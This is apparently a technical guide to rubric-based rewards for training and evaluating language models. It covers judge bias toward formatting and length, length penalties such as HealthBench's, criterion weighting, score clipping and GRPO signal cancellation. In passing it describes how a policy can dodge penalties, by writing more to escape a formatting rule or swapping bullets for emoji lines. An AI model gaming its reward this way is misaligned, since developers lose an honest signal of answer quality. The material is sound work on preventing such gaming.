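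A rubric in the judge's prompt did little to reduce the bias. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and Claude's rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the scores lowered the bias to 0.60 for Gemini and 0.49 for Claude.

In all these tests, the judges compared two answers and gave one overall verdict. Formatting probably influences a judge less when it only decides whether an answer names starch recrystallisation, but Soumik did not test that. The experiments date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. Soumik has released the paired answers, so developers can repeat the test on current judges.

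### Judges' preference for length

Judges differ more in how they treat length. Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version, with bias scores of +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12, a difference of only six pairs. Both scores became positive when the prompt asked for reasoning, so changing a judge's instructions can also change its length bias.

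When Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so they do detect missing content. But three of them also rewarded text that added nothing.

Reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an answer a single score, can have the same fault. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested one called FsfairX on pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It picked the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. With exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% when the better answer had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer. In an example about why leaves change colour, FsfairX scored a padded answer with bold phrases and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher (−3.0312)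 than a short, correct one (−3.0468). But a smaller reward model, GRM, did about equally well whether the better answer was longer or shorter.

A rubric can favour length even when the judge is unbiased. Most positive criteria check whether a response contains something, so every extra sentence is another chance to meet one. If the rubric has no penalties, an extra sentence can never lower the score.

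### Writing a formatting penalty

"Too much formatting" fails as a criterion because the judge has to decide which formatting counts, how much is too much and whether the answer needed it. A judge that favours markdown may rarely find too much of it.

The bread rubric's version is better: "Uses headings, bullets or bold text in an answer of a few sentences". It names the marks and the kind of answer. But it makes no exception for a user who asked for a list, and it depends on the length of the answer, which the policy controls. A policy can escape the penalty by keeping the bullets and writing more. The condition should therefore describe the question:

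> One or two paragraphs are enough to answer the question, the user has not asked for a list, table or other layout, and the answer contains a heading, a list, a table or bold text. (−3)

This is a compound criterion, which judges tend to score less reliably. But two of its conditions depend only on the prompt, so the rubric's writer can settle them before judging begins. If a universal penalty covers thousands of prompts, a model can label each prompt "plain prose" or "structure allowed", and a person can check a sample of the labels. The judge or program then only has to look for the formatting marks. This also works with a judge like Rubricon's, which is not given the question.

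Whoever labels the prompts needs the whole conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, built a medical question-answering system at the company TietAI and tested it on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations. In 115 of these cases the user sends a follow-up message, and the standard evaluation script passes only the last message to the system being tested. In one of their examples, the user asks what the FODMAP diet is (it restricts certain carbohydrates) and then asks for a table of permitted foods. If the user then added "and for children?", a label based only on that message would lead to a penalty for using a table.

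When the user asks for structure, the rubric should reward it as well as lift the formatting penalty. With a criterion such as "presents the permitted foods as a table (+3)", a policy that has learned to strip all formatting loses points on that prompt. The rubric should also reward structure when the request is implied, as in a comparison of four phones on price, weight and battery life, where a table is easier to use than a paragraph.

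The rubric's author also has to decide whether a single mark should trigger the penalty. One bold drug dose in two paragraphs probably helps the reader, so the criterion might exempt a single bold phrase. A policy may also replace the listed marks with, for example, emoji at the start of each line or a row of labels followed by colons. A separate criterion, "breaks a connected explanation into fragments or labelled lines", covers these, but a judge has to apply it.

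### What a program should count

Counting marks is a mechanical check in Liu and Wang's sense, so a program should do it. This also keeps the judge's preference for markdown from affecting the count. Shinoda and colleagues measure style this way, counting characters for length, blank lines for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold text, and exclamation marks. The program should skip blocks of code, because double asterisks also mean "to the power of" in Python, and a hash sign can start a comment in code as well as a heading.

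A program can also easily detect repetition by comparing lines. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, studied medical models that answer with a ranked list of possibilities. A model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions produced lists averaging 142 items, because it soon began to repeat itself.

Detecting padding requires a judge, because a program cannot tell whether a sentence adds anything. The criterion should describe padding in specific terms, such as "repeats the question, announces what the answer will cover, or makes the same point twice". The item that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist served this purpose.

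| Check | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt call for structure? | The rubric's author, or a model whose labels a person samples | Once for each prompt |
| Number of headings, list items, tables and bold phrases | Program | For each answer |
| Length in characters or words | Program | For each answer |
| Repeated lines or items | Program | For each answer |
| Padding, or prose broken into fragments | Judge | For each answer |

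The program can also remove the formatting marks before the judge reads the answer for content. Soumik recommends either this or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. For answer B in the bread example, the program would record the heading and bullets, deduct three points, and pass plain sentences to the judge. The total would still be 7, but the judge's taste in formatting could no longer affect it. The marks shouldn't be removed when the layout carries information, since a table without its columns is hard to read. Answers to prompts labelled "structure allowed" should reach the judge unchanged.

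A developer can check whether a penalty cancels the judge's preference by scoring pairs like Soumik's with the full rubric and comparing how often the formatted answer wins with how often people choose it. The penalty must also be proportionate to the weights of the other criteria.

### Three formulas for penalising length

A length penalty can deduct a fixed amount for each character, start deducting only near a limit, or multiply the whole score by a factor that lowers it. Below, s is the rubric score and L is the length of the answer.

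**Linear:** s − c × (L − L₀). Each character costs the same amount c, measured from a reference length L₀.

A ramp penalty reduces a score s to s − p × (L − a) / (b − a) when the response length L is between a and b. The deduction is zero up to a and stays at p beyond b.

**Factor:** s × f, where f is 1 up to some length and falls after that.

The next table shows the points lost out of 100. The linear rate comes from HealthBench Professional (c = 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ per character, with L₀ = 2,000), and the other constants are examples. The ramp begins at 3,000 characters and reaches its full 10 points at 4,000. The factor falls by 0.05 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000.

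| Length in characters | Linear | Ramp | Factor, answer scoring 80 | Factor, answer scoring 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 2.9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 5.9 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 6,000 | 11.8 | 10 | 16 | 4 |

The linear rule is the simplest, but in GRPO training it favours ever shorter answers until they begin to miss criteria. Suppose four answers meet the same criteria and have 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 and 2,300 characters. The largest deduction is only 0.9 points, but their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and would be the same if c were 100 times larger.

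A ramp avoids this because all lengths below its starting point score the same, though answers may then grow until they reach that point. The penalty stops growing at the ramp's upper end, b. An answer of 6,000 characters loses the same 10 points as one of 5,000, so a policy that already writes at that length gets no signal to write less. The upper end should therefore be longer than any answer the policy currently produces.

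The factor lowers a good answer's score more than a poor one's, which may be what a rubric author wants if padding matters most in answers that people will actually use. However, it raises negative scores. The haemophilia answer that scored −3 out of 25 has a raw score of −0.12, and a factor of 0.9 would raise it to −0.108, so a longer bad answer would outscore a shorter one with the same faults. Applying the factor only to positive scores fixes this.

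Shinoda and colleagues tested a linear length penalty on reward models, subtracting 0.001 from the score for each character. In the leaf example, the padded answer scored only 0.0156 higher, so the penalty would have reversed the order if that answer was at least 16 characters longer. The penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer. Overall, the model's accuracy rose by three points.

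A more aggressive correction, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it from the score, shows how a penalty can go too far. On a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

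Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models, with and without the linear penalty, to choose training examples for two policies. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the penalty made answers 17% to 28% shorter. Win rates against GPT-4-turbo's answers fell by 3 to 7 points, while win rates adjusted for length rose by about as much. GPT-4-turbo was also the judge, so the unadjusted win rates may partly reflect a preference for long answers. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether readers would have preferred the shorter answers.

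No single length limit suits every prompt. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, from charts to open-ended descriptions, and conclude that training on a mixture of tasks requires matching the reward function to the type of task. A length penalty can also vary by task. It can start rising at a few hundred characters for a simple factual question and not apply to an essay that the user asked for.

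### HealthBench's length adjustment

HealthBench Professional uses the linear formula:

adjusted score = score − 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ × (length − 2,000)

An answer of 4,000 characters is 2,000 over the reference length, so it loses 2,000 × 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0588, or 5.9 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, the penalty is 7.84 × 10⁻⁵ per extra character, so the same answer loses 15.7 points.

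The constant determines how much text a criterion can justify. If a rubric's positive weights add up to 25, a 1-point criterion is worth 4 points out of 100. Meeting it offsets the penalty for about 1,360 extra characters on HealthBench Professional but only about 510, or roughly 85 words, on HealthBench Hard. A model that writes a long paragraph to meet a minor criterion would therefore raise its score on HealthBench Professional but lower it on HealthBench Hard.

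Accounts of the rule differ on whether answers under 2,000 characters gain points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a deduction for each character beyond 2,000, which leaves the scores of shorter answers unchanged. But the formula as written adds points to shorter answers. A 1,000-character answer gains 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 on HealthBench Hard. An empty answer, which has a rubric score of zero, would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard.

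Such a bonus would be risky in training, where a policy might learn to give very short answers to hard questions because they score better than honest attempts. In evaluation it mostly makes results harder to compare. Anyone who reports adjusted scores should state which version they used and include the unadjusted score and the average length.

The adjustment also has little effect on short replies. An answer about bread with 300 characters of padding would lose only 0.9 points for the padding and would still be far below the 2,000-character reference length. A rubric for everyday questions needs a lower reference length and a steeper rate.

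### How one developer shortened its answers

Cruz and Rey-Blanco responded to the adjustment by changing their system's instructions. They gave the component that writes the final answer a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and a checking component trimmed the result to 3,000. The instructions listed what to cut, including transitional filler, preambles and headings over a single sentence. They also listed what to keep: drug names and doses, score thresholds, time windows, warning signs and the alternative diagnoses under consideration. A rubric's author could use both lists. The first describes padding that a judge can recognise, and the second could become positive criteria that a shortened answer must still meet.

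The average answer length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7, but the standard error was about 2.3, so the improvement could easily be noise.

The gain of about 1.1 points is also smaller than the length adjustment alone should have produced. At HealthBench Professional's rate, cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. If the reported scores include the adjustment, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco's explanation implies, the rubric score before adjustment must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The shorter answers would then have met fewer criteria, despite the instruction to keep the clinical content.

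With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9, although a footnote in *MDIA* describes the change as a rise. The shorter answers may have lost content, or Gemini may have failed to detect the extra text in the longer ones, since it was one of the judges that scored padded answers higher in Soumik's test. Answers marked by clinicians would help to separate the two explanations.

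Cruz and Rey-Blanco also grouped their answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. They attribute the low scores to missing clinical facts. But the short answers may include refusals and failed runs, or come from questions the system handled poorly, so the figures don't show that lengthening a short answer would improve it.

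The grouping explains their choice of target. If the averages exclude the adjustment, an answer of 2,500 characters would have an adjusted score of about 66.5, and one of 4,500 characters about 63.6. The longer answers met slightly more criteria, but not enough to offset the penalty for their length.

### Penalties that remove useful structure

A formatting rule can lower scores when it applies to the wrong questions. An earlier version of MDIA used a fixed two-section template whenever a brief prompt seemed to ask for a document. In a trial on 50 questions the score rose by 3.4 points, so Cruz and Rey-Blanco adopted the rule. On all 525 questions the score fell by 2.5 points with one judge and 2.7 with the other. The template had also appeared in answers to requests for advice and lists of possible diagnoses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on surgery questions and fell by 22.0 on rheumatology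 questions, though these groups were small (17 and 8 questions). Cruz and Rey-Blanco blamed the condition that triggered the template rather than the template itself, and suggested a separate classifier to decide when to use it.

Training can make this kind of error harder to undo. Taveekitworachai and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers in the form of ranked lists, and it kept producing lists even when the prompt asked for something else. Its accuracy on questions that required a short answer was 1.2%, against 43.2% for the starting model. This was because the scoring program could not extract an answer in the required form. The model still had its medical knowledge, since it scored 48.9% when the prompt asked for a list. Three models that they trained on lists with reinforcement learning scored 19% to 30% on short answers, still well below the starting model.

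Neither experiment trained a model against a formatting penalty, so the risk of doing so is an inference. If training on lists can teach a model to write them regardless of the request, training against lists could teach it to avoid them even when the request calls for them. The risk is greatest when nearly all the training prompts are short questions, because structure then rarely earns points.

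A length penalty can remove useful content in the same way, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment in which shorter answers did not restore quality. The training set should therefore include prompts that ask for tables, numbered steps and long documents, with positive criteria that reward the model for supplying them. The developer can run a separate set of such prompts before and after training and measure how often the model provides the requested layout. If the rate falls while the rubric score rises, the penalty is affecting answers that its author meant to exempt.

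## Setting weights and turning verdicts into one number

Weights determine how criteria trade off against each other. For example, headings and bullets raise an answer's score only if they earn more points on other criteria than the formatting penalty subtracts. Answers A and B to the bread question tie when the penalty equals the two points that B earns for its storage advice.

An author can use the tie to choose the penalty. It is hard to rate how bad formatting is in the abstract, but the author can ask how much useful content they would give up to avoid it. Someone who would give up the storage advice to get plain prose, but would accept bullets to get the fact about temperature, should set the penalty between 2 and 3.

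The penalty for a false claim also determines when guessing raises the average score. Suppose a model names a cause for staling that is right with probability p, and an answer naming no cause scores 0. If a correct cause earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 4, guessing raises the average score whenever p is above 4/9, or 44%, so the rubric rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. If the rubric's author wants the model to name a cause only when it is right at least 80% of the time, the penalty has to be 20 points, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20.

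### Allowing for the judge's errors

These weights assume a judge that makes no mistakes. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a bulleted layout raises the chance that the judge marks each positive criterion as met by 10 percentage points, and that the judge notices the formatting 80% of the time. The positive criteria are worth 10 points in total, so the layout earns 1.0 point on average.

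| Penalty | Average deduction | Average gain from the layout | Net effect of formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| −2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| −3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.4 |

With a one-point penalty, the rubric rewards the formatting it is meant to discourage. The penalty discourages formatting only above 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 points. If the author wants formatting to lower the score by an average of three points after the judge's errors, the weight has to be (3 + 1)/0.8 = 5. If the judge also marks 5% of plain answers as formatted, it penalises formatted answers only 75 percentage points more often than plain ones, and the weight has to rise to about 5.3.

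If a program counts the formatting marks and strips them before the judge reads the answer, these corrections are unnecessary and a −3 penalty lowers the score by three points. Otherwise, the right weight for the penalty changes during training, because formatting can't raise the score on a criterion the judge already marks true every time. The bonus from formatting therefore shrinks as the policy improves.

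The bonus also grows with the size of the rubric. For a question with 50 positive points, the same layout would earn 5.0 points, while a −3 penalty would still deduct only 2.4. A universal formatting penalty with one fixed weight can therefore be large enough for short rubrics but too small for long ones. *QUBRIC* (2026), a method for designing questions and rubrics together, avoids fixed points for universal criteria such as safety, factuality and formatting. It computes the weighted share of universal criteria that an answer meets and the same share for prompt-specific criteria, multiplies each by its own constant, and adds the results. If the universal part counts for 0.4 of the reward and formatting has a quarter of the universal weight, formatting is worth 0.1 on every prompt, however many specific criteria there are.

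### How authors choose weights

The most direct method is to ask people to assign the points, as HealthBench did with its physicians. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, collected 10,000 tasks about images, with 84,403 criteria, and had contributors rate each criterion from 1 to 5. Low ratings were for helpful details, and high ratings were for criteria that, if failed, would substantially change whether the answer was correct or useful. Criteria on style and presentation averaged 2.30, against 3.74 for reasoning about the image, and made up only 2.8% of all criteria. A fault in style therefore lowered the score only slightly on most of these tasks.

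Named tiers replace individual weights with a few labels, each with a fixed weight. Gunjal and colleagues used four tiers, in which an optional criterion is worth 0.3 and an avoided pitfall is worth 0.8 in one version of the paper and 0.9 in another. Avoiding any pitfall, however minor, therefore counts for more than meeting two optional criteria. Tiers are easier to apply consistently than a 20-point scale, but they give a clumsy sentence the same weight as a fatal dose if both are labelled "pitfall".

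A language model can also set the weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every criterion counts the same, and an answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats one that correctly says Paris because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. To set the weights, Yang, Pan and colleagues ask a model which of two criteria matters more for the question, and repeat this for every pair. They argue that models are unreliable at assigning all the weights at once.

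The method turns these choices into weights in four steps:

1. The model compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two choices disagree, the pair counts as equally important.
2. Each accepted choice becomes a ratio. If the ratio is 2, the more important criterion should weigh twice as much as the other.
3. The program arranges the ratios in a table and computes its principal eigenvector, the set of weights that best reconciles all of them.
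4. If the choices contradict each other too much, the model sees its earlier reasons and compares the pairs again.

If the model ranks the cause above the temperature in the bread rubric, and both above storage advice, a ratio of 2 gives them weights of 4.9, 3.1 and 2.0 points out of 10. These are very close to the rubric's own 5, 3 and 2, though a larger ratio would spread them further apart. A rubric with 10 criteria needs 90 comparisons in each round, but the weights need to be set only once per question because they don't depend on the answers.

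Yang and colleagues report that these weights agreed with human preferences between answers more often than uniform weights did on six benchmarks, and led to better policies when used in training. But their formula requires every weight to be zero or more, so it doesn't directly cover penalties. A rubric author would have to reword each fault as something to avoid, and the comparison would still not account for how often the judge misses the fault.

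The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one rating, weighing the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues found that this trained better policies than a fixed weighted sum. With rubrics written by GPT-4o, the policy trained on single ratings scored 31.9% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the one trained on the weighted sum scored 29.8%. With o3-mini's rubrics, the scores were 31.1% and 25.6%. The researchers conclude that a judge can balance the criteria to suit each question. In a separate test of the single-rating method, removing the weights from the rubric made little difference (37.6% without them, 37.2% with them), so the judge may have relied mostly on its own weighting of the criteria.

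The disadvantage is that nobody can then say how much a fault lowers the score. If the trained model uses too many bullets, the rubric's author can't raise the penalty from 3 to 5, and can only reword the instructions and hope the judge penalises bullets more. Using GPT-4o-mini for both the rewards and the final grades may also have favoured this variant.

### Two formulas for the final score

Two formulas are commonly used to turn points into a score. Let P be the positive points an answer earns and N the penalty points it incurs. Let W₊ be the sum of all positive weights in the rubric and W₋ the sum of all penalties without their minus signs. In the bread rubric, W₊ is 10 and W₋ is 7.

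**Positive-total score:** x = (P − N) / W₊

**All-weights score:** y = (P + W₋ − N) / (W₊ + W₋)

Wang and colleagues train with the positive-total score, which HealthBench also uses. The all-weights score comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). An answer gets credit for every penalty it avoids, so this score always lies between 0 and 1.

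| Answer to the bread question | P | N | Positive-total score | All-weights score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, no storage advice | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B: complete, formatted | 10 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Complete, formatted, with a false claim | 10 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The two columns put the four answers in the same order, and this holds for any rubric. From the definition of x, P − N equals W₊x. Putting that into the definition of y gives

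y = (W₊x + W₋) / (W₊ + W₋),

which for the bread rubric is y = (10x + 7)/17. The totals W₊ and W₋ are the same for every answer to a given prompt. So y is x multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and whichever answer has the higher x also has the higher y. GRPO therefore learns the same from either score, as long as nothing clips them.

The constants differ across prompts, and the formulas can disagree about which model is better. Suppose a benchmark has two questions with 10 positive points each, and only the second has penalties, which total 10 points.

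| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-total score, question 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Positive-total score, question 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | **0.75** |
| All-weights score, question 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All-weights score, question 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **0.825** | **0.775** |

On question 2, the all-weights score halves the gap between the models, from 0.40 to 0.20, because penalties make up half of the total weight. The score therefore gives less influence to the questions with the heaviest penalties, which may be the ones where mistakes matter most. The conversion in Maurya and colleagues' WHBench also credits avoided penalties, but it doesn't have this problem because every question has the same 23 criteria and so the same constants.

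For a benchmark, the positive-total score is easier to interpret because an empty answer scores zero. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training data, every weight was positive, so the two formulas would have given identical rewards.

### Cutting scores off at zero

The positive-total score can be negative, and some developers clip it at zero, which limits how much a penalty can lower it. If a bread answer gives only the fact about temperature and also makes a false claim, its total is 3 − 4 = −1 points, which is clipped to 0. Adding bullets lowers the total to −4, but the score stays at 0, as it would with any further fault. Adding the storage advice as well would not raise the score, since −4 + 2 is still below zero.

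With a floor at zero, a penalty can remove only the points an answer has earned on other criteria. Raising the penalty for false claims from 4 points to 40 would not change this answer's score. The floor weakens penalties most for answers that earn few points, which are common early in training. An unclipped positive-total score doesn't have this problem, and neither does the all-weights score, which reaches zero only when an answer meets no positive criterion and commits every fault.

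Accounts of HealthBench differ on whether it clips each answer's score or only the average. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper clips each answer's score to the range from 0 to 1, so the haemophilia answer, with −3 points out of 25, scores 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a rule that allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average over all of them. Under that rule, the same answer scores −0.12 and lowers the average.

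The second account, that the average is clipped, is probably right. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which tested models on 610 mental health conversations with the benchmark's reference scorer, also describes it this way. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) and *InclusionMed* (2026) do too, for length-adjusted scores. The account also fits a published result. Ravichandran and colleagues list an average of 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HealthBench Hard. If every answer had a floor of zero, nearly all 1,000 answers would have had to score close to zero, whereas negative scores could offset many reasonably good ones.

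Clipping each answer's score at zero can give a very different result from clipping only the average. A model that scores 0.60 on half of the conversations and −0.40 on the other half averages 0.30 if each answer is clipped, and 0.10 if only the average is. Ravichandran and colleagues compare their own assistant's score of 0.68 on HealthBench Hard with a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5. If their score was clipped per answer and the published one was not, some of that gap comes from the clipping.

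Other benchmarks are explicit about whether they keep negative scores. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and cultural knowledge, deliberately keeps them because a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads the user as well as failing to help. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores several dimensions separately and clips each score to the range from 0 to 100. In three of these dimensions, an omission earns nothing and an error subtracts half of the criterion's points. With four equal criteria, one met and three wrong, the total is 25 − 37.5 = −12.5, which becomes 0. Errors in one dimension therefore can't reduce the score in another, which makes each score easier to read, but the clipping hides how bad the worst answers are.

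### Penalties that every answer triggers

A penalty can also fail when the policy always commits the fault. GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, and a deduction that applies to every answer lowers the average by the same amount. Suppose all four answers in a group use bullets, and their content earns 10, 8, 8 and 5 points. Deducting 2 points from each for bullets lowers the average from 7.75 to 5.75, so each answer's difference from the average stays the same and the penalty doesn't train the policy to stop using bullets.

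| Answer | Content points | Total with −3 | Total with −30 | Advantage with either penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −20 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | −22 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | −22 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −25 | −1.54 |

The advantages are the same with either penalty or with none, so the policy learns about the content but not about the bullets. With clipping, the −30 penalty makes all four totals zero, so the advantages disappear and the policy stops learning about the content as well.

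The penalty affects training only when at least one answer in the group avoids the fault. If the policy writes plain prose in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 contains a plain answer about 15% of the time. When one appears and the answers are otherwise equal, its advantage is about +3.9 whatever the size of the penalty. So a developer who sees no change in formatting should first check how often the policy writes plain prose. If it almost never does, a larger weight won't help, but asking for plain prose in some of the training prompts might. One baseline in *RuACT* (2026) uses the rubric to guide generation, which can similarly add missing behaviour to the group.

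The same cancellation applies to positive criteria that every answer meets or that none does. Tyagi and colleagues measured how common this is before training. They used two policies to sample groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their image dataset, and had GPT-5.4-mini mark every criterion. Depending on the policy and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in the group, and 20% to 33% were met by none. About half of the criteria therefore gave GRPO no training signal. The same was true of about half of the criteria with the highest weights, so a criterion's weight did not indicate whether it would provide a signal.

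### Separating importance from usefulness in training

Tyagi and colleagues conclude that a criterion's weight has been used both to express how much the criterion matters in a finished answer and to determine how much it influences the model at a given point in training. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation and adjusts a copy of them for training.

The method first groups the criteria into categories, such as truthfulness and style, and gives every category the same share of the reward. Within a category, it measures how much the verdicts on each criterion vary across the group of answers. Criteria that vary more than the category's average get a larger weight, and those that vary less get a smaller one. Every weight must stay between 0.67 and 1.5 times its original value, and each update moves it a fifth of the way to the new value. Finally, the method rescales the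 weights so the category's share stays the same.

Suppose the three positive bread criteria form one category, and that all the answers name the cause, half mention the temperature and none gives storage advice. The temperature criterion starts with 3 of the category's 10 points, or 30%. Its share rises to about 34% after one update and approaches 49% if the pattern persists. The other two criteria keep some weight, so they still count if the answers start to differ on them.

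Moving weight away from criteria that cancel has a limited effect. If the answers differed only on temperature, GRPO would produce the same advantages with either set of weights, because it divides by the spread of the scores. When answers differ on several criteria, the new weights change how much each difference counts relative to the others. They can also break ties between answers that meet different criteria but have the same total. They can't make a penalty that every answer triggers affect the advantages.

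Giving every category the same share of the score also overrides the weights the author set for individual criteria. If a style category held only the formatting penalty and the other category held the three content criteria, avoiding bullets would count as much as all the content together. An author who uses this method therefore has to choose the categories as carefully as the weights.

POW3R requires non-negative weights, so for the HealthBench training runs Tyagi and colleagues turned each penalty into credit for avoiding the fault and reworded the judge's instructions to match. They then scored the trained policies on 500 hard HealthBench prompts using the original criteria and penalties.

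| Policy | Before training | Fixed weighted sum | Equal categories, fixed weights | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 29.9% | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 28.1% |

Each figure for a trained model is the average of three runs. POW3R beat the fixed sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points, but equal categories alone account for 0.8 to 1.7 points, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on tracking the policy. On the image tasks, POW3R beat the fixed sum by 1.7 to 2.1 points, and equal categories again accounted for nearly half. POW3R also learned faster. On the image tasks, one policy reached a validation score of 46% by step 83, while the fixed sum took until step 249, though Tyagi and colleagues checked the score only every 83 steps. A reward of 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else barely changed the scores. Only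 2% to 4% of HealthBench answers were perfect before training, so most groups probably had no perfect answer to reinforce.

*RuACT* tests a simpler version of the idea. It multiplies each criterion's weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers in the group that meet the criterion. The factor is 1 when all the answers pass or all fail, and rises to 1.5 when half pass. A developer could add this to an existing training run with a few lines of code.

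Both versions work poorly with an unreliable judge. If the judge's verdicts on a criterion are close to random, about half of the answers will pass, and the criterion will receive the largest possible boost. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the verdicts would carry over into the weights, and random errors would too. A vague criterion such as "appropriate tone" could gain influence because the judge marks it inconsistently.

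Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this with a method from exam design. They assume that each answer has a single underlying quality, z, and that the chance of meeting a criterion rises with z. Each criterion has a difficulty, the quality at which half of the answers would pass, and a discrimination, how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question and criterion, and it keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward for an answer is the value of z that best explains all its verdicts. A criterion with random verdicts has low discrimination and therefore little influence on the reward.

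A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. When the judge marked only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they were likely to be, the result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full marking. Each figure comes from a single training run. The measure also counts all criteria equally, so a small gain could hide a loss on the important ones.

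The assumption of a single quality is hardest to defend for penalties on formatting and length. If the answers with the best content are also the longest and most heavily formatted, better answers are more likely to incur the formatting penalty, which the model rules out. If formatting is unrelated to content, the penalty gets a low discrimination and almost no influence, even if the rubric's author set it at five points because users dislike bullets. An author who wants to keep that weight can leave such penalties out of the estimate and subtract them from the reward at a fixed weight.

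## Checking that the judge applies the rubric as written

Discounting noisy criteria limits the harm from a judge's random errors, but it misses mistakes the judge makes every time, because those verdicts are consistent. To find such mistakes, a developer has to compare the judge's verdicts on each criterion with verdicts from a more reliable source.

### Counting false passes and false fails

The developer starts with a sample of answers like those the judge will mark. People, or a panel of stronger models, give each answer a reference verdict on every criterion, and the judge then marks the same answers. The judge's verdict is a false pass if it gives an answer more points than the reference verdict would, and a false fail if it gives fewer. Here are invented results for 100 answers to the bread question.

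| Criterion | Weight | True according to people | Judge wrongly says true | Judge wrongly says false | Agreement | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names starch recrystallisation as the cause | +5 | 60 | 12 | 2 | 86% | +0.50 |
| States that staling is fastest at fridge temperature | +3 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0 |
| Makes a false claim | −4 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 92% | +0.24 |

On the starch criterion, the 12 wrong "true" verdicts are false passes, because they give five points to answers that never name the cause. On the penalty, a wrong "true" is a false fail, because it takes four points from an answer without the fault. The penalty's false passes are the seven cases where the judge missed the fault. Adding up all the wrong "true" verdicts in a rubric with penalties therefore mixes errors that raise scores with errors that lower them.

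The last two rows show the same agreement, but the judge caught only three of the ten false claims. A judge that never looked for false claims would still agree with people on 90% of the answers. Serious faults tend to be rare, so the figure to report for a penalty is the share of real faults the judge catches. With these verdicts, a false claim lowers an answer's score by about 1.2 points on average instead of 4. The starch criterion keeps more of its value, about 3.3 of 5 points, even though its agreement is lower.

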